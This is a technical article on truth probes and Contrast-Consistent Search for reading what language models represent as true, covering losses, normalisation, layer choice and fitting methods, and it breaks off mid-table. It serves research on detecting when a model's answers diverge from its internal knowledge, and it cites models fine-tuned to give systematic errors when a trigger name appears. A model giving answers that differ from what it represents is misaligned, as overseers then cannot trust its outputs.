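# How probe architecture and regularisation affect the truth-like features found in language model activations

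## Truth probes and the contrast-consistent objective

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text the model has just processed is true. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS searches for a probe that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Many features besides truth have this property, so the design of the probe affects which one it tracks.

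A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. One of Microsoft's DeBERTa models, the example in the coding walkthrough *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision*, has 48 layers and 1,536 numbers in each activation. A probe is a classifier trained on these activations while the model stays fixed. Probes were in use before CCS, and *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) traces them to Alain and Bengio, who used them to measure how well the hidden layers of a deep network separate different features.

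### Why activations, and why no labels

Asking a language model whether a claim is true may not reveal whether the model represents it as true, because training doesn't aim at truth. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that human raters approve of may make errors that the raters can't detect. In either case, the activations might still carry information that the output lacks.

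There is some evidence that probes can stay accurate when a model's own answers become less accurate. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years). The accuracy of the answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a CCS probe on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the other models barely reacted to the prefix. A prefix of correct answers also had much the same effect, so the drop may come from unusual input rather than from imitation of falsehoods. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in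 the prompt, and found that linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still gave the answer the model would have given without the trained-in error.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose one way that a model trained only to predict the next token could come to represent truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, separating the two helps to predict what comes next. Their one-layer toy model, trained on such data, developed a linear separation between true and false statements. This leaves open how large models actually acquire the encoding.

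CCS replaces labels with a logical constraint. The motivation is that people can't answer some questions reliably, so the labels for them are missing or wrong, and a probe fitted to human labels may track human judgement rather than whatever the model represents. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) points out that even on easy questions, nobody has a ground truth for what the model knows, only for what people think they know.

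### From one question to two probabilities

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and answer it both ways:

- x+ is "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x− is "Are cats mammals? No"

A contrast pair consists of two texts that give mutually exclusive answers to the same question. Exactly one of the texts is true, and the person who builds the pair needn't know which. For example, a film review can end in "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. If a question has more than two possible answers, two must be chosen. For news articles with four possible topics, Burns and colleagues used the correct topic and a random wrong one, in shuffled order. Building such a pair requires the correct label, although the probe never receives it.

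The model processes each text in a pair separately. By default, Burns and colleagues took the last layer's activation at the last token, which gives two vectors, φ(x+) and φ(x−). They then subtracted the mean of all the φ(x+) vectors from each φ(x+), and did the same for φ(x−), because otherwise the easiest difference to find is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".

A linear probe turns each vector into a probability:

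p(x) = sigmoid(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here θ holds one weight for each component of the activation, θ·φ(x) is the weighted sum, and b is a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For activations with 1,536 components, the probe has 1,537 adjustable numbers. θ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies.

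### The loss, worked by hand

Write p+ for p(x+) and p− for p(x−). If the probe tracks truth, the two should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

consistency = [p+ − (1 − p−)]²

On its own this term has a useless solution. A probe that returns 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly. So CCS adds a confidence loss, which pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero:

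confidence = min(p+, p−)²

This second term would also fail alone, since a probe could return 0 for everything. Training minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all contrast pairs. Afterwards the probe's answer to a question is the average of its two estimates that "Yes" is right:

p̃ = ½[p+ + (1 − p−)]

If the probe returns p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The prediction is p̃ = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The table lists this case and some others.

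| p+ | p− | Consistency | Confidence | Total | p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A probe that ignores its input and returns the same number c for every text has a loss of (2c − 1)² + c², or 5c² − 4c + 1. This is smallest at c = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. The probe's prediction is 0.5 whatever c is, so it never favours either answer. A probe whose training loss has settled at 0.20 has therefore probably learned nothing from the activations.

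The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence term rewards a small lower probability but gives no matching reward for a large upper one. The rows for 0.9/0.2 and 0.8/0.1 show the effect on real predictions. Both give p̃ = 0.85 and miss consistency by the same amount, but the first has a loss of 0.05 and the second 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues call this an unmotivated downwards bias and use a symmetrised loss in their own experiments.

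A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so no probe has a loss of exactly zero. Training can keep lowering the loss on well-separated pairs by making θ longer, unless something such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) limits its length.

### Which side is "true"?

The rows for 0.9/0.2 and 0.2/0.9 have the same loss, 0.05, but one prediction is "Yes" and the other is "No". CCS therefore sorts the questions into two clusters without indicating which one means "Yes". In a linear probe, reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p, which swaps p+ and p− when they add up to 1. The random starting point of training determines which of the two versions it produces.

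Burns and colleagues computed accuracy under both readings in their evaluations and kept the higher figure. The walkthrough's code does the same by taking the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still follows this convention when it tests CCS. The convention departs slightly from working without labels, because the choice uses the test answers. It also means that no CCS result can fall below 50%. A classifier that guessed independently at random on 400 test questions would score about 52% on average under this rule.

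Burns and colleagues proposed using conjunctions to identify, without labels, which cluster contains the false statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one cluster and "seven is an even number" in the other. If the clusters correspond to truth and falsehood, exactly one of these statements is true. Even without knowing which, we can infer that joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The cluster where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false one.

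The 2022 paper makes the proposal in an appendix, as something possible in principle, and doesn't test it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. The method could fail because of how the probe behaves on compound sentences. After about 500 evaluations, *CCS on Compound Sentences* reports that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to transfer to compound ones, or the reverse, in the language model Llama 2 70B, with some transfer in Llama 3 70B. Fixing the sign takes only one bit of information, so a majority vote over many compound sentences could work with a fairly unreliable probe, but not with one that is at chance level or errs in the same direction each time.

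### The 2022 experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six language models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They used ten datasets that cover sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. From each dataset they drew 1,000 examples with balanced labels (500 for COPA, the smallest), used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased every example with about nine prompts. They trained the probe ten times from random starting points, each time for 1,000 passes over the data, and kept the run with the lowest loss without using the labels to choose it.

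The table compares CCS with two reference points. It shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts. Calibrated zero-shot takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability when asked directly, after shifting the threshold so that half of the predictions fall on each answer. The supervised ceiling is a logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations that CCS uses.

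| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beats the model's own answers by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap to the supervised ceiling. It also varies less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

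Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of these averages is at most about 0.8 points, so sampling noise in the questions probably does not explain CCS's lead over zero-shot. The variation across models is a bigger reason for caution. T5 alone, with a gap of 12.7 points, accounts for more than half of the average advantage, and on RoBERTa CCS does worse than zero-shot. CCS was also scored on the better of two readings on each test set, while zero-shot was not. The results best support the more modest claim that a probe trained without labels can recover answers from activations well above chance, and sometimes more accurately than the model's output.

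A newer label-free method, ICM, has since outperformed CCS at getting answers from language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports 67.0% for CCS against 77.0% for ICM on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 63.0% against 90.9% on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 53.0% against 68.0% on a third benchmark, Alpaca. The CCS figures already reflect the best layer and the better sign. CCS is still interesting because its objective is simple enough to analyse.

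All these results come from linear probes. Burns and colleagues remark that "nonlinear projections can also work", but they report no accuracy or loss for one in the main text or the appendices. The walkthrough, which takes much of its code from the paper's repository, builds only a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists errors in the released code, including a missing sigmoid in the linear probe, which anyone rerunning that version should check for, but it doesn't compare architectures. Evidence for or against the remark about nonlinear probes therefore has to come from elsewhere.

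### Many probes, one low loss

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features in a language model would satisfy the same consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss alone does not guarantee this, because a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could return p+ = 1 and p− = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both loss terms would then be zero for every pair, and p̃ would indicate whether the letter count is even. A training set of 600 questions allows 2^600 such assignments, all with zero loss.

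The proof shows that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a weighted sum of real activations can express them or, if it can, that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues state both limits explicitly. Their experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. In some settings, probes that differed only in their random starting values learned different features of the same data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) also lists sensitivity to the starting point among the method's problems, and describes the two-term objective as only partially understood three years after its introduction.

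Restarting training ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss doesn't ensure that the probe tracks truth, because probes that track other features can also reach a low loss. This leaves open what determines which of these low-loss probes training returns.

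## Choosing the layer and normalising the activations

CCS tends to pick up whichever difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is largest. The researcher influences which difference is largest before training starts, by choosing which token and layer to take activations from and what to subtract from them.

### The largest difference within a pair

The ending ("Yes" or "No") usually changes the activations more than truth does. For example, suppose that activations had only two components, one for the ending and one for truth. The right answer is "Yes" for question A and "No" for question B.

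| Text | Raw activation | After subtracting the mean of its half |
|---|---|---|
| A, "Yes" (true) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A, "No" (false) | (−4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| B, "Yes" (false) | (4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| B, "No" (true) | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) |

On the raw activations, the output of a probe with θ = (1, 0) and no bias depends only on the ending. It is 0.98 for both "Yes" texts and 0.02 for both "No" texts, which gives a CCS loss of 0.0003. The output of a probe with θ = (0, 1) depends only on truth and is either 0.73 or 0.27, which gives a loss of 0.07. Training would favour the first probe, even though it predicts "Yes" for every question.

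The mean of the "Yes" half is (4, 0) and the mean of the "No" half is (−4, 0). Subtracting each mean from its own half sets the ending component to zero and leaves the truth component unchanged. A probe that uses only the ending component now returns 0.5 for every text, with a loss of 0.25. Subtracting a single mean from all four points would change nothing, because that mean is (0, 0).

The truth component survives the subtraction because "Yes" is right for half of the questions. If "Yes" were right for both, the mean of the "Yes" half would be (4, 1) and the subtraction would leave only zeros. If "Yes" were right for three questions out of four, the truth components of the "Yes" half would become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The signs would still be correct, but the component for the rarer answer would be three times as large in magnitude as the others. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets,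 which someone with unlabelled questions can't do directly.

The means also depend on the texts used to compute them. Burns and colleagues computed separate means for each prompt wording and, when testing whether a probe transfers between datasets, for each dataset. Their transfer results therefore depend on having an unlabelled sample of the new questions, because a single question doesn't provide a usable mean.

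### Scaling

Burns and colleagues also rescale each half by a single number, based on the average length of its activations and the square root of the number of components. They call this "less essential" than subtracting the mean and expect many other choices to work, but the appendix that describes the scaling gives no accuracy figures for the alternatives.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, instead write this step as division by the standard deviation. Dividing each component by its own standard deviation can change which feature is most prominent. If one component has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, dividing both by the same number keeps the first a hundred times larger. Dividing each by its own standard deviation makes them equal, so a faint feature, or plain noise, can compete with a strong one.

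The scale of the activations also affects how easily training can produce confident probabilities. The smaller the activations, the larger the norm of θ must be to move the sigmoid's output away from 0.5, and weight decay penalises a large norm. A weight decay setting that works with one scaling may therefore be too strong with another.

### When subtracting the mean isn't enough

Subtracting the mean removes the part of the ending's effect that is the same for every question and leaves anything that varies from question to question.

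Laurito and colleagues demonstrate this with film reviews, building on the random-word experiment of Farquhar and colleagues. Every text ends with a sentiment label ("positive" or "negative") followed by an irrelevant word, such as "banana" in half of the pairs and "shed" in the other half. Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so the word alone doesn't distinguish them. But a language model may also have a direction for the *combination* of word and label. Suppose the component along this direction is 3 for "positive … banana" and "negative … shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. Between the positive and negative texts, it goes from 3 to −3 in a "banana" pair and from −3 to 3 in a "shed" pair. Its mean over each half is zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change it. A probe that reads this component is consistent and confident on every pair, but its answer depends only on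 the word.

Laurito and colleagues explain why CCS would prefer such a component to truth. Take any direction, and let X and Y be the projections of a pair's two activations onto it. Since both have a mean of zero after the subtraction, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. Directions along which the pair differences vary a lot therefore tend to have a low CCS loss. In the example, the word component has differences of ±6 and a variance of 36, while a truth component of ±1 has differences of ±2 and a variance of 4.

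Their remedy, cluster normalisation, works as follows:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. Truth, the label, and the combination of label and word take opposite values in the two texts, so they cancel. What the texts share, including the word itself, remains.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance, with a minimum of five pairs per cluster.
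3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" texts from the "positive" texts and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" texts.
4. Train CCS, or another label-free probe, on the result.

In the "banana" cluster, the combination component averages 3 over the "positive" texts and −3 over the "negative" texts, so step 3 removes it. Burns and colleagues used the same idea with groups they already knew, normalising each prompt wording separately.

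The table shows accuracies in per cent for the language model Mistral-7B, using activations from layer 24, about three quarters of the way through the network. The "top component" method splits the pair differences along the direction in which they vary most. The last column is the supervised ceiling.

| Data | Method | One mean per half | Cluster normalisation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
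| Reviews with a random word | Top component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with a stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Reviews with a stated opinion | Top component | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| General claims, plain prompt | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| General claims, "professor" prompt | CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |

Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes in each setting and applied the ordinary normalisation to the test data in both columns, so the gains come from a better probe rather than cleaner test data.

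The random-word result is convincing, since both methods start near chance and end around 80%. The result for stated opinions, where each prompt includes the view of a fictional character called Alice, is harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute the gain to removing Alice's opinion. But they report that with ordinary normalisation only a few of the Mistral probes tracked her opinion, so most of the inaccurate probes must have tracked something else. The top-component method was at 68% before any clustering, which also suggests that her opinion wasn't the most prominent feature.

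Across six models and four depths, cluster normalisation usually helped with random words but helped less with opinions, and it made the opinion results worse on Phi-2. In a further experiment, where the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, ordinary CCS was already accurate without normalisation. Farquhar and colleagues had found CCS inaccurate in this setting with a model about ten times larger, and Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller models don't represent the implied opinion as strongly.

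Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. The last two rows of the table show this limit. Telling the model that a careful "Professor Smith" is answering raises CCS accuracy on general claims from 66% to 76%, and clustering doesn't change that gap because there is no distractor for it to remove.

Two other weaknesses follow from how the method works. If the correct answers are balanced overall, a cluster of five pairs has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only pairs with the same correct answer, in which case step 3 removes truth along with the distractor. The method also can't remove a distractor that differs between the two texts in a pair, because averaging the pair would cancel it just as it cancels truth, so clustering wouldn't find it. Schouten and Bloem found such a distractor in COPA, a dataset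 of everyday causes and effects, where the two possible answers often differ in sentiment. The most strongly contrasting direction tracked whether the chosen answer described something good or bad, while the next one predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

### Which layer

Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, but some of their results favour earlier ones. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate on middle layers than on the last. Both models consist of an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. With absurd answers placed before the questions, CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA's encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on its decoder, a drop similar to that of the model's own answers. (Anyone who uses an encoder has to feed it the proposed answer as well as the question. Otherwise both halves of a pair have identical activations.)

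A later replication, using a modified version of the 2022 code, tested the effect of adding text after the answer. It compared the last layer with one eight layers earlier. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the added text made no difference at either layer. On GPT-J, which has 28 layers and processes text from left to right, the two layers performed about equally well without added text. Adding a full stop did not reduce accuracy, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate on the last layer. It stayed more accurate on the earlier layer.

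A supervised probe on GPT-J's last layer kept its accuracy despite the added text, so the information was still there even though CCS no longer found it. CCS may have failed because the last layer of a left-to-right model mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which may have little to do with whether an earlier answer was right. This explanation fits "That's right!" better than "Mark for this question:", since the mark should depend on the answer.

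Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained supervised linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating true ones as false and false ones as true. This error disappeared in the middle layers.

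To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that flips when a sentence contains "not", and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for roughly 33%, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't flip dominated. High test accuracy at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the probe has found truth, unless the test set includes negated statements.

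No single layer was best for every task. Arithmetic statements, and statements that require counting over a longer list, became separable later in the network than simple facts. A layer chosen using easy factual questions may be too early for questions that require the model to work something out.

Other comparisons also favour the middle layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the accuracy of supervised probes peaked there for every model and dataset tested. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding the average difference between activations for truthful and untruthful examples changes a model's truthfulness most in the middle layers. This suggests that the model uses the information there and doesn't merely store it.

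These were supervised probes, or interventions built from labelled data, so they indicate which layers contain information about truth, but not which layers CCS will work on. There is less evidence on CCS itself. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran CCS on every layer of 16 models, but to separate harmful statements from safe ones rather than true from false. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 52.4% of layers reached 62.5% accuracy and 28% reached 75%. In smaller models, only 19% and 1.6% of layers reached these levels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports that CCS accuracy varied significantly by layer on its three benchmarks.

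Trying every layer and reporting the best one uses labels and inflates the result. If CCS had learned nothing at any of 32 layers, and the layers behaved independently, the best layer would still score nearly 56% on 400 test questions, given that CCS is scored with whichever sign gives the higher accuracy. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller. A safer procedure is to choose the layer on one labelled dataset and report accuracy on another. Burns and colleagues chose between encoder and decoder without labels by taking whichever generally had the lower CCS loss, but a feature other than truth can also give a low loss.

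### Which token

In a model that processes text from left to right, only the answer token and the tokens after it can carry information about the answer. Researchers can therefore probe either the answer itself or the punctuation that follows it.

Schouten and Bloem tested CCS at the answer token and at the full stop on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B and 30 random starting points. On simple comparisons, CCS averaged 100% at the answer token and 91% at the full stop. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% at the answer token and 85% at the full stop. On statements about cities, it averaged 99% at both.

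In the cities result, CCS worked at both tokens even though the activations differed greatly between them. At the answer token, the direction in which the pair differences vary most separated true from false statements with 99% accuracy. At the full stop, the direction of greatest variance was at chance (51%), while the direction with the second most variance reached 97%. A method that uses only the direction of greatest variance would have failed at the full stop.

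The position of the answer matters less in models that read in both directions. Burns and colleagues placed the sentiment label near the start of the prompt, before the review, and took the activation at the last token. On DeBERTa, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, about the same as with the label at the end. GPT-J's sensitivity to added text suggests that this may not hold for a left-to-right model.

### The order of the choices

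The first step is to choose the token and layer, because each combination has its own means and clusters. The mean has to be subtracted before searching for distractors, because the effect of the ending would otherwise hide them. The table lists the signs of a mistake at each step. Detecting most of them requires a small set of labelled questions.

| Step | Symptom of a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the token | The strongest direction in the pair differences is at chance, while a weaker one separates true from false. |
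| 2. Choose the layer | Too late: text after the answer lowers CCS accuracy but not supervised accuracy. Too early: the probe gets negated statements backwards. |
| 3. Subtract each half's mean, for each prompt and dataset separately | The loss is low, but nearly all predictions are "Yes", or nearly all are "No". |
| 4. Look for clusters and normalise within them | The loss is low and supervised accuracy is high, but the CCS predictions follow a word, a topic or the prompt wording. |
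| 5. Set the scale | The probabilities stay near 0.5 and the loss stays at 0.20 or above, although a supervised probe succeeds. |

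## Fitting a linear probe: which direction each method picks

Fitting a linear probe means choosing its weights θ and bias b. Only the direction of θ affects which answers the probe gives. Fitting methods tend to produce different directions, but two methods can produce nearly perpendicular directions and be equally accurate.

### Only the direction affects the answer

In what follows, φ+ and φ− are the normalised activations of a pair. The probe answers "Yes" when its averaged prediction, p̃ = ½[p+ + (1 − p−)], is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, reduce this condition to a simpler one:

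1. p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p+ > p−.
2. For a linear probe, this means sigmoid(θ·φ+ + b) > sigmoid(θ·φ− + b).
3. The sigmoid always increases with its input, so the condition becomes θ·φ+ + b > θ·φ− + b.
4. The bias cancels, which leaves θ·(φ+ − φ−) > 0.

The length of θ doesn't matter either, because multiplying θ by a positive number leaves the sign of θ·(φ+ − φ−) unchanged. Length and bias do affect the probabilities and the loss. For example, take a probe with zero bias and a pair with θ·φ+ = 0.6 and θ·φ− = 0.2.

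| Change to the probe | p+ | p− | p̃ | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| θ ten times as long | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.55 |
| θ ten times as long, b = −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer is "Yes" in every row, although the loss ranges from 0.01 to 1.55. Length and bias can still affect accuracy indirectly by influencing where θ points when training stops. A penalty on length has a similar effect.

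The condition also means that true and false texts needn't lie on opposite sides of a plane. Fry and colleagues plotted activations from a small T5 model on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, and found true and false texts on both sides of the line where the CCS probe returns 0.5. A probe can therefore be accurate at comparing the two texts in a pair but unreliable at scoring a single statement.

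The supervised ceiling in Burns and colleagues is a logistic regression given φ+ and φ− side by side, with separate weights for each, so it isn't limited to one direction as CCS is. Fry and colleagues trained a supervised probe of the same form as the CCS probe. It averaged 86.7% over five datasets and four sets of activations, compared with 71.1% for CCS. A single direction can therefore do much better than the one CCS usually finds.

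### Two directions for one feature

Schouten and Bloem distinguish between the direction that separates true texts from false ones and the direction in which an activation would have to move to represent a true text instead of a false one. They call this movement translation. The two directions differ when another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction.

Suppose activations have two components. Truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0). The topic adds (2, 2) for questions about cities and (−2, −2) for questions about animals.

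| Text | Activation | Along (1, 0) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, cities | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| False, cities | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| True, animals | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, animals | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The translation direction is (1, 0). A probe that uses it with no bias gets only half of the single texts right, because it also responds to the topic. The separating direction is (1, −1), whose second component cancels the effect of the topic. In this example, subtracting the mean of each half changes nothing if "Yes" is right for half of the questions on each topic.

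Both directions classify every pair correctly. The two texts in a pair share a topic, so the topic cancels in the difference φ+ − φ−, which is (2, 0) when "Yes" is right and (−2, 0) when "No" is right.

Two common supervised methods give different directions here. Logistic regression minimises the average of −log p over true texts and −log(1 − p) over false ones. It tends towards (1, −1), because that direction separates individual texts with the widest margin. It uses any component that helps classify the training data, even one that carries no information about truth by itself. When there are more components than texts, it can usually separate the training data perfectly, partly by fitting noise.

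The difference of class means takes

θ = (mean of the true texts) − (mean of the false texts)

which is (2, 0) in the example. With contrast pairs, this is also the average of the pair differences when each is taken as true text minus false text. The research group EleutherAI cites Marks and Tegmark (2023), among others, for evidence that this direction generalises well. A likely reason is that it ignores how the other components vary within each class, so it can't adapt to patterns that hold only in the training data. It can still pick up a feature that is correlated with truth there. If most of the true texts were about cities, the difference of means would include part of the topic direction.

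The distinction also matters for interventions, because changing how a model treats a statement requires the translation direction. Schouten and Bloem credit Marks and Tegmark with pointing out that correlated features can prevent a classifier from finding that direction. High classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that adding θ to the activations will have the intended effect.

### Directions found without labels

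The simplest label-free method takes the top principal component of the pair differences. It finds the unit vector θ that maximises

mean of [θ·(φ+ − φ−)]²

This method resembles the difference of class means, except that squaring removes the need to know which text in each pair is true. In the example, it chooses (1, 0) because all the differences lie on that axis. It fails when another feature differs more within pairs than truth does.

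The top component maximises the mean of (x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy, where x = θ·φ+ and y = θ·φ−. This is the expansion used earlier to explain why CCS tends to pick directions with large pair differences. EleutherAI points out that the −2xy term already rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, although the method has no explicit consistency term.

Burns and colleagues also tested a bimodal search, which looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight groups. With z = θ·(φ+ − φ−), it minimises

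[variance of the negative z + variance of the positive z] / variance of all z

This ratio, unlike the top component, doesn't change if every z is multiplied by the same number. Burns and colleagues wanted this property because a network can store the same information at any scale, as long as its later layers compensate.

CCS tends to favour directions that separate true texts from false ones. In the example, its loss is 0.74 for θ = (1, 0), because both texts about cities get a high probability and both texts about animals get a low one. For θ = (1, −1), the loss is 0.07. If θ can grow without limit, every direction between (1, −0.5) and (1, −1.5) can bring the loss close to zero, because all of them separate the true texts from the false ones. Which of these directions training returns therefore depends partly on the starting point and the optimiser.

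The symmetrised loss of Farquhar and colleagues replaces the confidence term with

min(p+, p−, 1 − p+, 1 − p−)²

This removes the downwards bias. The predictions 0.9/0.2 and 0.8/0.1 now have the same loss, 0.02, and so do constant predictions of 0.6 and 0.4. But the confidence term is now close to zero whenever either probability is near 0 or 1. A pair with p+ = 0.99 and p− = 0.5 has a loss of 0.49 under the original version and 0.24 under the symmetrised one, and nearly all of the 0.24 comes from the consistency term. The correction changes the probe's answers only if it makes training find a different direction.

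### From CCS to an eigenvector

The sigmoid makes it hard to see what CCS optimises. Fry and colleagues replaced its loss with one that uses x and y directly:

L = λ × mean of (x + y)² − (1 − λ) × mean of (x − y)²

Here θ has length 1, and the researcher chooses λ between 0 and 1. The first term penalises pairs whose midpoint is far from zero, because their probabilities would be inconsistent. The second favours pairs whose two texts are far apart. They call this the midpoint-displacement loss.

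They then looked for the value of λ that gave directions most like those of CCS, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if perpendicular). The best value was between 0.90 and 0.99 for every model and dataset, so CCS behaves as though it gives much more weight to the midpoints than to the distances. With these values, the average cosine with CCS was 0.63, compared with 0.78 between CCS probes from different starting points and 0.17 between the top component and CCS.

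In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem reach a closely related objective by another route. They argue that consistency means little along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. If x and y are both close to zero, the two probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to 1 whatever the texts contain. What matters is whether the sums x + y are small *relative to* x and y themselves. One version of their method subtracts the variance of the activations from the variance of the sums, which leaves only the products of x and y. It therefore finds the unit vector that maximises

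mean of (−xy)

They call this difference-relative contrast (DRC). Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, DRC is the midpoint-displacement loss with λ = 0.5. Setting λ = 0 gives the top component. This loss therefore covers three methods, and the direction it picks rotates gradually as λ grows.

| λ | Method | Direction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top principal component | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | Difference-relative contrast | (1, −0.88) |
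| 0.95 | Closest to CCS | (1, −0.99) |

For any fixed λ, the loss is a quadratic function of θ, and the best θ is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the activations, meaning a vector that the matrix only rescales. Fry and colleagues used gradient descent, but a computer can find this eigenvector directly, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. The sign of θ remains ambiguous, because if θ is an eigenvector then so is −θ.

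Schouten and Bloem also propose a version that divides the variance of the sums by the variance of the activations instead of subtracting. In the example, this ratio is zero along (1, −1), so the method finds the separating direction exactly. They had hoped to find the translation direction by applying the same idea to the pair differences, but this gives the same set of eigenvectors.

The table shows accuracies in per cent for Llama 2 7B at layer 16, with the lowest, median and highest CCS result over 30 starting points.

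| Dataset and token | CCS lowest | CCS median | CCS highest | Top component | DRC |
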